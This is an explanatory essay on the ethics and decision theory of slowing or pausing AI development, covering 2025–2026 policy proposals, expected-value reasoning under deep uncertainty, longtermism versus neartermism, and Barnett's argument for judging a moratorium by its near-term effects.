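# Near-term and long-run consequences in decisions about AI development under deep uncertainty

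## The choice about the pace of AI, and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing fast, and governments have some say in how fast. A government can let AI companies go at their own speed, slow them down (for instance by demanding safety tests before each new model), make them stop for a few months, or ban the most capable systems altogether. The choice affects people alive now, such as the patient who gets a new treatment five years sooner or later, the worker who keeps or loses a job, and, if the gravest warnings are right, everyone an uncontrolled AI would kill. It also affects the generations, civilisations and perhaps artificial minds that come afterwards, for up to billions of years. Researchers can partly estimate the effects on people alive now. The effects on the far future may be impossible to predict, but they may also be far larger. How to weigh the two is a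 problem in ethics and decision theory, and in 2025 and 2026 legislators had to face it too.

### Ways of slowing AI

"Slowing AI" covers several different policies. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) included a general slowdown, such as from a fall in funding, a shift of money and people away from the more dangerous lines of work, and a halt to certain kinds of system until there is strong confidence that they are safe, which for some could mean a permanent halt. Governments can slow AI by restricting the production and sale of the computing hardware it needs. Laboratories can agree in advance on when they would stop a line of research, and journals can withhold details of results. When Grace wrote, people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed such policies as futile or extreme.

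A moratorium is an enforced halt to developing AI beyond some level, for a fixed or open-ended period. A pause is a halt that is short or that companies undertake voluntarily. The length of a halt matters a good deal. A three-month pause might delay a medical discovery by three months, whereas an open-ended moratorium might mean that most people now alive never benefit from the discovery.

### Who asked for what in 2025 and 2026

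The most sweeping demand came from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long written about the dangers of AI, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) summarises their demand as a global ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure that supports it and on research into better algorithms. Their proposed treaty has no end date, although Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Also in 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published an open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence. Over 50,000 people signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety.

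A milder request came from inside the industry in July 2026, when 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a letter entitled "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The frontier is the most capable AI that exists at a given time. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace "automated AI development", meaning AI that does the research behind its own successors. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) pointed out that the signatories wanted the ability to slow development later and had not asked anyone to slow down yet. One reason to ask a government for help is that,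 according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no single laboratory can slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone held back.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He proposed three steps, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*: outside evaluators with permanent access to each company, then common standards among companies in democracies, then an attempt at global coordination. Amodei thought even an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk" of a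 serious failure, provided companies spent the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Casar in the US Congress the same month, goes much further. It would permanently ban any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the then Republican-controlled Congress.

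On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, list the main items: mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators embedded in the laboratories, government authority to block training or release, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one. Anthropic had already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Hours later, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a related proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, which could loosen as safety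 techniques improve. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September.

Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He argues that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. Some critics find his plan far too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said nothing in it would prevent AI development from accelerating dramatically from today's pace. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project objected that nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a given model might become, so model-by-model approval could simply become a rubber stamp for companies to carry on.

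Opponents of regulation also object to the November plan. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called it "regulatory capture", by which he meant rules whose fixed costs large companies can absorb and small ones cannot. He does not object to companies slowing down voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, that Sacks would rely on product liability, the law that makes firms pay for harm from defective products, rather than have an official approve each model. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that he thinks the fear is "becoming a panic". According to the commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump answered the September appeal with "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping dismissed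 it as a "Cold War playbook". At the start of December, VandeHei and Allen had no new laws to report, though the Business Times judged that the Democrats' victories in the November elections had made some more likely.

Much of this disagreement is about feasibility. A moratorium may achieve little if one country stops and its rivals do not, and a person could oppose it for that reason alone. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz, again as thezvi, wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it bound every relevant party. This is the right question for anyone in the debate, because the answer depends on how much weight a person gives to the different consequences of waiting. Stating that answer exactly requires a few terms from decision theory and ethics.

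### Expected value, risk and deep uncertainty

The standard method for choosing between options with uncertain outcomes is to compare their expected values. One takes each possible outcome of an option, multiplies its value by its probability, and adds up the results. Suppose that a health ministry must decide whether to license a vaccine. There is a 90% chance that the vaccine works as hoped and saves 100 lives, and a 10% chance that a hidden side effect makes it cost 400 lives on balance. The expected value of licensing it is

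0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50 lives saved.

Refusing the licence has an expected value of zero, so the ministry should grant it. The figure of 50 lives saved is an average weighted by probability, and no possible outcome saves exactly that number. It also depends on the probability of the side effect. At 20% the two options tie, and above 20% the ministry should refuse.

Decision theorists use "risk" in a narrow sense for cases where the probabilities are known. A ministry with trial results from 50,000 volunteers is close to that position. Under deep uncertainty, the evidence does not fix precise probabilities, and some of the possibilities that matter have not occurred to anyone. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, note that philosophers have no agreed definition of the term, but that its usual features are a severe lack of evidence (or evidence that points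 in several directions), no knowledge of frequencies or chances, and unawareness of relevant factors. A decision about superintelligence has all of these features. For example, there are no records of earlier superintelligences that we could use to estimate how often they turn on their makers.

On the orthodox Bayesian view, a rational person in such a case still has a single probability for every proposition, however weak the evidence. Kollin and colleagues instead represent a decision-maker's beliefs with a credal set, which is the set of all probability assignments compatible with the evidence. They do this mainly because any single number would be arbitrary and a spread of numbers reflects thin evidence more faithfully. The arbitrariness is worst for the possibilities that nobody has thought of, which they cover with a single catch-all proposition. It is hard to see what could justify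 giving "something else happens" a probability of 7% rather than 12%. They admit that it is not easy to spell out what "compatible with the evidence" means.

A credal set changes what it takes for one option to be better than another. On the rule that Kollin and colleagues adopt, option *a* is at least as good as option *b* only if

V<sub>P</sub>(*a*) ≥ V<sub>P</sub>(*b*) for every P in the credal set,

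where V<sub>P</sub> is the expected value worked out with the probability assignment P. Take the vaccine again, this time without the trial, and suppose that the evidence allows any probability of the side effect between 10% and 30%. The expected value of a licence now runs from 50 lives saved to 50 lives lost. Some assignments in the set favour the licence and others favour refusal, so neither option is better, and they are not equally good either. A decision-maker who is in this position about the total consequences of an option is clueless about it, in the philosophers' sense of the word. Imprecision need not lead there. If the evidence had confined the probability to between 5% and 15%, the expected value would have run from 75 lives saved down to 25, and every assignment in the set would have favoured the licence.

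### Whose interests count, and how far ahead

An existential risk is a threat of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Such risks are especially important in longtermism, which Kollin and colleagues describe roughly as the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. Longtermists usually limit this claim to the most important decisions. Neartermism gives priority to near-term effects.

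A separate distinction concerns whose welfare counts. On the person-affecting view, as Bostrom uses the term, only the interests of people who already exist matter. (Philosophers also apply the label to a wider family of views, but the narrow sense is the useful one here.) The impersonal view also counts the interests of people who may come to exist, depending on what we do. A policy whose only effect was that a billion more people lived happily in the year 3000 would be an enormous good on the impersonal view, but would count for nothing on the person-affecting view, since none of those people exists today.

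Neartermism and the person-affecting view are different positions. Someone may care about future people as much as present ones and still decide by near-term effects, because they think nobody can tell which policy would be best for future people. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues from this kind of unpredictability that a moratorium should be judged by its near-term effects. Concern for existing people can also involve a long horizon. In modelling when to launch superintelligence, Bostrom supposes that the medicine it makes possible could give people alive today a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Near-term consequences are those that fall within the lifetimes of people alive now, however long they live, and long-run consequences are those for the people who come after them.

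### Why near-term against long-run is not benefits against risks

AI has both benefits and dangers in the near term and in the long run. Yet arguments about AI often pair the benefits with the present and the dangers with the future, as if the choice were between cures for today's patients and safety for distant descendants.

| | If AI goes well | If AI goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| **People alive now** | Cures, longer lives, higher incomes | Lost jobs, AI-assisted attacks, at worst the death of everyone |
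| **Those who come after** | A flourishing civilisation, safer from other threats | No later generations, or a permanently worse future |

Extinction is both a near-term and a long-run consequence. If it came within the next few decades, it would kill roughly 8 billion people alive today and prevent every later generation. Bostrom's model counts only existing people, and it treats an AI catastrophe as the immediate death of all of them. AI's benefits also have both near-term and long-run consequences. Bostrom expects that a well-behaved superintelligence would help avert wars and engineered diseases, so a long moratorium could leave civilisation exposed to those dangers for longer, harming later generations as well as people alive today.

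A neartermist therefore has good reason to care about extinction, but disagrees with a longtermist about how much is at stake. A neartermist who considers only existing people counts the loss of their lives and whatever those lives would have contained. A longtermist also counts everyone who would have come later, and those people may be far more numerous. Even counting only people now living, a policy that lowered the probability of near-term extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation.

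## The argument for judging a moratorium by its near-term effects

If later generations count too, those 80 million lives are a tiny part of what is at stake. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how small that part is. Barnett treats this reasoning as the first step in the usual case for delaying AI, and Barnett's own argument is easiest to understand as a reply to it.

### Why a small cut in risk could outweigh any gain in speed

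Bostrom starts with an apparent argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If an advanced civilisation could support 10<sup>10</sup> people around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time. Each century of delay in settling it would then mean about that many fewer lives, or more than 10<sup>13</sup> fewer per second. He regards this as the conservative estimate because it assumes people remain biological. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10<sup>38</sup> lives per century.

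On these numbers, bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity could. Yet Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Human actions could realistically delay settlement by only years or decades, whereas galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay would waste only a tiny fraction of the time that would be lost to extinction. He estimates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

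The figure is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that the settled future would last L years, each as good as the next. A delay of D years costs roughly a fraction D/L of its value, and lowering the probability of extinction by Δp gains roughly a fraction Δp. The two balance when

D = Δp × L.

With Δp = 0.01 and L = 1 billion years, D is 10 million years. By the same formula, a ten-year moratorium would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than one part in 100 million.

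Bostrom states most of what this requires. Future lives must be worth living, and their value must add up, so that one happy life does not count for less because many others exist. Goods must not lose much of their value merely by coming later, although he thinks the conclusion survives some discounting. The conclusion also requires that someone can tell which actions make the good future more likely, and this requirement matters more for AI policy than the others.

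### What the same paper implies if only existing people count

Bostrom also asks what a person-affecting utilitarian should do. His version of the view covers both existing people and those who will come to exist, but in practice future people rarely affect its conclusions. Almost any action that greatly affects the future also changes who is born, so there is usually no particular future person whom it makes better or worse off. Extinction is then bad only insofar as it harms the people it kills or makes past lives worse.

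Suppose first that nobody now alive could live to enjoy the settlement of space. Extinction would then take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive when he wrote. He puts this loss in the same "big ballpark" as world poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would be very important but would not override everything else.

However, he doubts that anyone should be so sure. Medicine might learn to halt ageing within the lifetime of some people now alive, and given the poor record of technological forecasting, he thinks it unwarranted to put the chance below, say, 1%. Those people might live for billions of subjective years, so even a 1% chance matters a great deal. It makes extinction worse, because extinction would destroy that chance, but it also makes delay worse, because people die of old age while they wait. A total utilitarian, who adds up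 the welfare of everyone who will ever live, should always choose safety over speed when the two conflict, but a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

### Barnett's five premises

Barnett published his argument in January 2026. He is a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces in which AI models learn to do jobs. The job site Welcome to the Jungle lists him as a former staff researcher at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. According to Fortune, he had left Epoch AI by the time Mechanize launched. In the company's launch statement, *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) write that they expect fully automating labour to create vast abundance, and that they want to bring this about "as soon as possible". A moratorium could therefore damage his business.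 That is a reason to check his estimates of the harms and benefits of delay, though it does not count against the logic of his argument.

The argument runs as follows:

1. People can reliably predict only the near-term effects of slowing AI.
2. Governments and citizens judge other policies by their near-term effects, and should judge AI policy in the same way.
3. An AI that killed humanity would replace it and carry civilisation on, so the loss would not be astronomical.
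4. Delay has large, predictable costs for people alive now, chiefly because it holds back medicine.
5. Delay buys little safety.

Barnett concludes that we should judge a moratorium by its near-term effects, and that those effects weigh against it. The claims about prediction, ordinary policy and replacement support the first conclusion, and the claims about medicine and safety support the second. Someone could accept the first conclusion and still want a moratorium, because they think that a year or two of delay would make AI much safer.

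The case for the method rests mostly on the claims about prediction and replacement together. Unpredictability is not enough by itself, because extinction seems to be an obvious exception. Nobody can foresee the politics of the year 3000, except that there will be no human politics if there are no humans. Barnett needs the claim about replacement to deal with this exception. If AIs would carry on a civilisation that might be better or worse than ours, then even human extinction has no predictable effect on the value of the far future. But even a modest reason to expect the AIs' future to be worse would make Bostrom's enormous numbers relevant again.

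Barnett also has a moral objection, which does not depend on prediction. If the sum includes 10<sup>23</sup> possible people, there are about 12 trillion for each person now alive, and the interests of the living make almost no difference to the total. He finds any ethics with this result unacceptable, and says he would reject it even if he thought AI more dangerous than he does. A longtermist can reply that each living person still counts for as much as anyone else, and that a government can inconvenience one village to protect a million people downstream without holding the villagers in contempt. But the longtermist must still accept that, if the sum does contain 10<sup>23</sup> people, no number of deaths among the living could change the decision except by affecting those who come later.

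### How governments treat the far future

Barnett's appeal to ordinary policy is attractive because nobody opposes a change in sales tax over its possible effects on the settlement of other galaxies. It is fair to ask why AI should be judged by a standard that we apply to nothing else. One answer is that hardly any other policy could plausibly affect whether humanity survives.

Governments' neglect of the far future supports Barnett's argument only if they neglect it because they cannot predict it. They may also neglect it because elections come every few years and unborn people have no vote. Government practice also has other features that Barnett would not want to copy. Bostrom remarks, in the online discussion of his 2026 paper, that voters and governments care relatively little about people in other countries. If common practice settled whose interests count, a government deciding about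 AI could largely ignore deaths abroad, which make up most of the deaths in Barnett's argument.

Participants in that discussion disagreed about whether governments neglect the far future. One commenter on Bostrom's paper argued that governments put enormous weight on people not yet conceived, citing climate rules that look many decades ahead and policies that aim to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. The commenter added that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on climate and nuclear waste than on amenities for the current population, and that once public debt is included, they may be taking more from future generations than they give. He recalled that his former institute in Oxford, and the philosopher Toby Ord in particular, had tried to bring future generations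 into British policymaking but had made very limited progress. Another participant pointed out that emissions keep rising after decades of debate, and cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the plainest terms, did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

Pensions are the weakest of the usual counterexamples. Pension policy is long-term planning for existing people, such as a 25-year-old worker who will draw a pension in the 2070s, so Barnett can accept all of it. Climate policy is a mixed case. A child born this year may well be alive in 2100, so much of the damage that climate policy tries to prevent would fall on existing people, but some would fall on later generations because the seas will keep rising for centuries.

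Nuclear waste is a counterexample to the claim that governments look only at near-term effects. Hardly anyone alive today will benefit from a container that is still sound in 300 years. However, physicists can calculate how radioactive the waste will be by then, and nobody doubts that a leak would be worse than no leak. The example therefore fits a narrower principle, that governments act on distant effects when they can tell whether those effects are good or bad. The commenter who raised the example holds a similar view, that governments have short horizons because the future is hard to predict, and that extinction is a rare case in which prediction is easy, because a country ceases to exist if all its people die.

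Common practice supports at most this narrower principle, that a government should ignore distant effects if they are unpredictable. The principle adds little to Barnett's argument because it leaves open whether the effects of extinction are unpredictable. Ordinary policy also takes unlikely near-term disasters into account. For example, regulators keep new drugs off the market until trials are complete, although some patients die in the meantime.

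### The break-even sum

Suppose, then, that only people now alive count. The costs and benefits of a moratorium can be put in the same unit, which is lives. Bostrom gives the number of deaths from all causes as 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, in a world population of about 8.2 billion. If the delayed AI would have prevented every one of those deaths, a one-year moratorium costs 62 million lives. To make up for this, it must lower the probability of extinction by

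62 million ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.76 percentage points.

This is the break-even risk reduction for one year. More generally, it is

Δp* = f × d × T ÷ N,

where d is the number of deaths per year, T the length of the delay in years, N the number of people alive, and f the share of deaths that the delayed AI would have prevented and other medicine would not.

Barnett contrasts two moratoriums. The first delays AI by one year and lowers the probability of extinction by ten percentage points. In expectation, it saves 820 million lives and loses 62 million, so it saves about 13 times as many as it loses. The second delays AI by ten years and lowers the probability by one point. In expectation, it saves 82 million lives and loses 620 million. A person who cares only about the living should support the first moratorium and oppose the second, so Barnett's method does not rule out moratoriums as such.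 For Bostrom's total utilitarian, both would be well worth the delay, because even a one-point reduction is worth millions of years of delay.

Barnett's own figure is nearly a billion deaths per decade, well above the current rate. Deaths will increase as populations age, and he allowed for this in an earlier calculation by assuming 68 million a year, but that gives only 680 million per decade. Using a billion would raise the break-even reduction for a ten-year moratorium from 7.6 points to about 12.

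The more important number is f. Setting f at 100% means that AI would have prevented every death, including those from accidents and murders, and that nothing else would have prevented any of them. If f is lower, the break-even reduction is lower in the same proportion.

| Share of deaths the delayed AI would have prevented | Break-even, one-year delay | Break-even, ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
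| 100% | 0.76 points | 7.6 points |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 3.8 points |
| 10% | 0.08 points | 0.76 points |

New treatments take years to spread, but this lowers the sum less than it might seem to. If AI would eventually have reduced deaths by a certain number per year, a one-year delay makes the whole decline happen a year later. The extra deaths still add up to that number, spread over a longer period.

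Counting lives also treats all deaths alike, though most people who die in an ordinary year are old. Suppose each of them would otherwise have lived ten more years. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, the figure Bostrom uses. If AI could prevent those deaths but not reverse ageing, the break-even reduction for a one-year delay, measured in years of life, would be 0.19 points instead of 0.76. If AI could make the old young again, old and young would have equally long lives to lose, and the figure would return to 0.76. Barnett's case is therefore strongest if AI cures ageing.

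Near-term harms include more than deaths. A commenter on Bostrom's paper objected that it compares long life with death and leaves out a worse possibility, in which a few powerful people control the AI and hold everyone else in permanent servitude. If a moratorium makes this less likely, that counts in its favour even on the narrowest neartermist view. A near-term assessment should also include lost jobs, as well as the higher incomes and better lives that AI may bring.

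### Uncertain harms and confident benefits

The sum depends on two forecasts about a technology that does not yet exist: how many deaths AI would prevent and how far delay would lower the risk of extinction. Barnett treats the danger as speculative and the medical gains as predictable, and an obvious objection is that he is sceptical only about the danger. For AI to save most of the people who would otherwise die, it must become extremely good at medicine, its treatments must work in human bodies, and people everywhere must be able to get them. Another commenter on Bostrom's paper lists ways access could fail, including capture by elites, the exclusion of whole countries and slow diffusion. The gains also depend on AI not killing these people first, which is the point in dispute.

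Barnett's partial reply is that an AI powerful enough to exterminate humanity would almost certainly be powerful enough to transform medicine, so anyone who takes the danger seriously has to take the benefits seriously too. This is a good answer to people who expect AI to be strong enough to kill everyone but too weak to cure Alzheimer's disease. But it shows only that AI could do both. Which it would do depends on its goals and who controls it, and the reply gives no reason to be more confident that AI would cure diseases than that it would kill everyone.

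He also concedes that his case for speed depends largely on the risk being low. He says delay would be rational for someone who thought the probability of extinction was high, say above 50%, while acceleration looks more sensible to someone who puts it below about 15%. These thresholds may be useful for deciding whether to build such an AI at all, but they do not settle whether to wait a year. If the risk is 10% and a year's work would halve it, waiting lowers the risk by five percentage points, far more than the break-even reduction, whereas a temporary moratorium gains nothing if the risk is 60% and waiting would not change it.

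A fairer procedure would assign probabilities to both forecasts. Suppose the delayed AI had a 50% chance of preventing half of all deaths and a 50% chance of preventing none. The expected value of f is then 25%, and a one-year moratorium breaks even at 0.19 points. Doubts about the benefits therefore make a moratorium easier to justify, while doubts about whether delay improves safety make it harder.

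Under deep uncertainty, though, there may be no single probability to use. The evidence might, for example, be consistent with a year's delay lowering the risk of extinction by anything from zero to three percentage points. Bostrom warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good, so the range might even extend below zero. The moratorium would then be better on some values in the range and worse on others. On the rule that Kollin and colleagues adopt, this means neither option is better, even if we leave future generations out of the comparison. Statisticians can predict next year's deaths from heart disease quite well, but they have no comparable record for predicting how a halt would change the chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 20 years. For Barnett's first premise to favour near-term effects, people must be able to estimate that change well enough to tell whether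 it is above or below the break-even figure.

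## What it means to be unable to predict the long run

The first premise of *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) also concerns the far future. Barnett thinks nobody can reliably predict how slowing AI would affect it, and he defends this with a comparison to housing policy. Researchers have plenty of data on housing, yet experts still disagree about what a given policy will do over the next 20 or 30 years. He therefore does not believe that anyone could know a policy's effects over billions of years.

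### Knowing less and caring less

Barnett sets the far future aside because we know too little about it. This differs from what economists call pure time preference, which is caring less about a benefit or harm merely because it comes later. Economists usually express pure time preference as an annual discount rate. At a rate of 1%, about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now count for as much as one death today.

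Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting the future only because it comes later is "ethically indefensible" and comes from a weak imagination (quoted in Kollin and colleagues). Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, likewise hold that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. Most moral philosophers agree, but economists are more divided. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, cite a survey in which 38% of academic economists with expertise in discounting endorsed a zero rate of pure time preference.

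Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit (1992), in *Against the Social Discount Rate*, warned against confusing impatience with uncertainty. Forecasts about distant events tend to be less reliable, which is a reason to give less weight to unreliable forecasts but not to care less about a distant event that we can confidently foresee. If a container of nuclear waste is certain to leak in a thousand years, a 1% annual discount rate makes the leak count for almost nothing, even though there is no uncertainty to justify discounting it. Uncertainty also does not grow steadily with time, although a discount rate treats it as if it did. Astronomers can predict an eclipse in 2150 much better than anyone can predict the winner of an election in 2040.

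The difference affects what should change a person's mind about AI. If someone showed Barnett that a moratorium would predictably improve the far future, his argument would give him no reason to ignore that benefit.

### How small acts come to have vast effects

The modern debate about unpredictable consequences began with James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), which argues against consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. *The Cluelessness Objection* (Chappell, 2023) adapts one of Lenman's examples. Many centuries ago, a doctor saves the life of a pregnant woman, which seems clearly good, but the woman turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler.

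Ordinary acts can have effects on this scale too. If you drive to work, you delay other travellers by a few seconds, and they delay others. Sooner or later this changes when some couple conceives, so a different sperm fertilises the egg and a different child is born. That child affects whom other people meet and when they have children, and after enough generations the whole population is different. Nobody can foresee whether the result will be better or worse, yet these unforeseen effects will almost certainly outweigh the foreseen ones. Lenman concludes that if consequentialism were true, we would have almost no idea what we ought to do. According to *Notes on Lenman* (2009), a handout from an MIT ethics course, this implies that a consequentialist could hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust.

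Non-consequentialists face this problem too, because any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, as Greaves (2016) points out in *Cluelessness*. She also rejects the replies that an act's effects fade over time and that its good and bad effects cancel out. The number of people who owe their existence to a chance delay grows from one generation to the next, though whether a delay to AI in particular would have lasting effects is a separate question. Good and bad effects also almost never cancel out. If each unforeseen effect is equally likely to make the world one unit better or one unit worse, then after *n* independent effects the total is on average about 0.8 × √*n* units from zero. That distance is about 80 units after 10,000 effects, and it keeps growing as effects accumulate.

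However, such effects can cancel in expectation. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to help a stranger across the road, and that her choice might affect whether a murderous dictator is born in the 22nd century. Helping might lead to his birth where walking on would have prevented it, or the reverse. She has no more reason to expect the one than the other, so she should give both the same probability, *p*. If the dictator would make the world worse by an amount *D*, this possibility changes the expected value of helping by

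*p* × (−*D*) + *p* × *D* = 0.

The same goes for every other unforeseen effect with this kind of symmetry. That leaves the benefit to the stranger, so she should help.

Lenman anticipated this reply and objected that it depends on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probabilities when no evidence favours any of them. In its general form the rule leads to contradictions. If you know only that I am about to take a book from a shelf, the rule seems to give a probability of one half that the book is red, since it is either red or not red. But if you list ten possible colours, the rule gives one tenth. Greaves accepts that the general rule is false, but thinks that some restricted version must be true, because medical statisticians rely on one whenever they begin an analysis with a "flat" prior. She thinks it clearly applies to the dictator case, since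 every story in which helping leads to the dictator has an exact and equally plausible counterpart in which walking on does.

I find Greaves's reply hard to resist for acts such as helping a stranger.

 It also leaves Barnett's conclusion intact for them: where the unknowns are symmetrical, we can decide by the effects we foresee.

### Reasons that do not cancel

Greaves calls these symmetrical cases simple cluelessness. Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons to think one option would systematically have better unforeseen effects, other reasons to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. Her best-known example is a charity that hands out malaria nets, but she also mentions large government decisions, such as whether to go to war or raise taxes for education. The principle of indifference does not help in these cases, because inconclusive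 arguments for and against a claim do not make its probability one half.

A moratorium on AI would have two kinds of long-run effects that are hard to predict. Like any large policy, it would change which couples meet and which children are born, and there is no reason to expect those changes to favour either imposing the moratorium or not. It would also affect the far future in ways that people can describe and argue about.

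Several of these effects would be good. Researchers would have more time to learn how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, which could prevent extinction or a future run by AI with bad goals. Governments would have more time to agree on who may control such systems, so a small group would be less likely to seize power permanently. The public could also think longer before handing over decisions it might never get back.

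Other effects of a halt would be bad. If some countries kept developing AI in secret, the first superintelligence might come from a less careful or more authoritarian developer. Computing hardware might keep improving during the halt, causing a sudden jump in AI progress afterwards. Civilisation would spend longer without AI's help against wars and engineered diseases. Barnett adds that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed the faults they found, and he thinks a halt would interrupt the same process in AI. He also points out that enforcing caution across a whole society takes coercion, and a state might keep its coercive powers after the danger had passed.

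These reasons do not cancel as the stories about the dictator do. The hope that researchers will use the time well has no exact counterpart on the other side, and the fear of a secret programme depends on quite different facts, such as how easily inspectors can find a data centre. Nothing guarantees that the two sides balance, and a person who studied all of this could come to favour one of them.

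### Why a near-term benefit may not settle the matter

In complex cluelessness, a small near-term benefit need not settle which option to choose, as it would in a tie. Greaves illustrates the difference with the story of Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally good piles of hay. The ass should have just picked one, and an extra mouthful in either pile would have given it a reason to choose that pile.

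Suppose, for illustration, that the future could hold 10<sup>14</sup> people, far fewer than Bostrom's estimate, and that the evidence is consistent with a one-year moratorium changing the probability of losing that future by anything from one percentage point down to one point up. The long-run effect then ranges from a trillion lives gained to a trillion lost. Subtracting 62 million lives, the most that would be lost to a year's delay at current death rates, leaves a range from 999,938 million gained to 1,000,062 million lost, which still includes both large gains and large losses.

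Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, applies the maximality rule to such a case. Under this rule, an option is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected value on every probability assignment in the credal set. He argues that because long-run effects dominate the sum and the evidence about them is so poor, someone who wants only to do the most good may be free to choose a charity that grants wishes to sick children over one that prevents malaria. By the same rule, a government that was clueless about a moratorium could permissibly impose one or not.

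This is a problem for Barnett. If the unknowns are symmetrical, near-term effects decide the question, but then he has to explain why the listed reasons about rivals, safety research and political power don't count. If the unknowns are complex, the maximality rule permits either choice and gives near-term effects no special role. To reach a verdict based on near-term effects in that case, he needs a further principle that allows a decision-maker to set the unpredictable effects aside.

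The maximality rule has its own difficulties, and Mogensen says only that we cannot rule it out. In an example he discusses from the philosopher Adam Elga, one bet pays $15 if a certain claim is false and costs $10 if it is true, and a second bet does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5. But if a person's probabilities for the claim run from 10% to 90%, the rule permits them to refuse each bet in turn and so give up the sure gain. Mogensen also admits he cannot prove that a rational person's probabilities must be so widely spread, and he is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right after all.

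Chappell worries that, on such views, we might have as much reason to fund a charity that spreads malaria as one that prevents it, which would suggest that an assumption is wrong. He would rely on the visible benefit of saving a life until a sceptic shows that another estimate is better. An orthodox Bayesian avoids the problem more directly by giving each possibility a single probability and acting on the resulting expected value. Greaves allows that this may be the correct response. It gives each decision-maker an answer, although two equally well-informed people may choose different probabilities and reach opposite verdicts on a moratorium.

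### Tangled causes

Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, borrows a distinction between sensitive and insensitive causes to explain why some long-run effects are so hard to judge. A light switch is a fairly insensitive cause, because it turns on the lamp whatever the weather or the mood of the people in the room. Suppose instead that helping a stranger changes the traffic, so that two people meet that day and later have a child who is alive 30 years from now. The help is a very sensitive cause of that person's existence, which also depended on countless other details. Sensitive causes typically produce simple cluelessness, while complex cluelessness typically comes from several fairly insensitive causes with conflicting effects.

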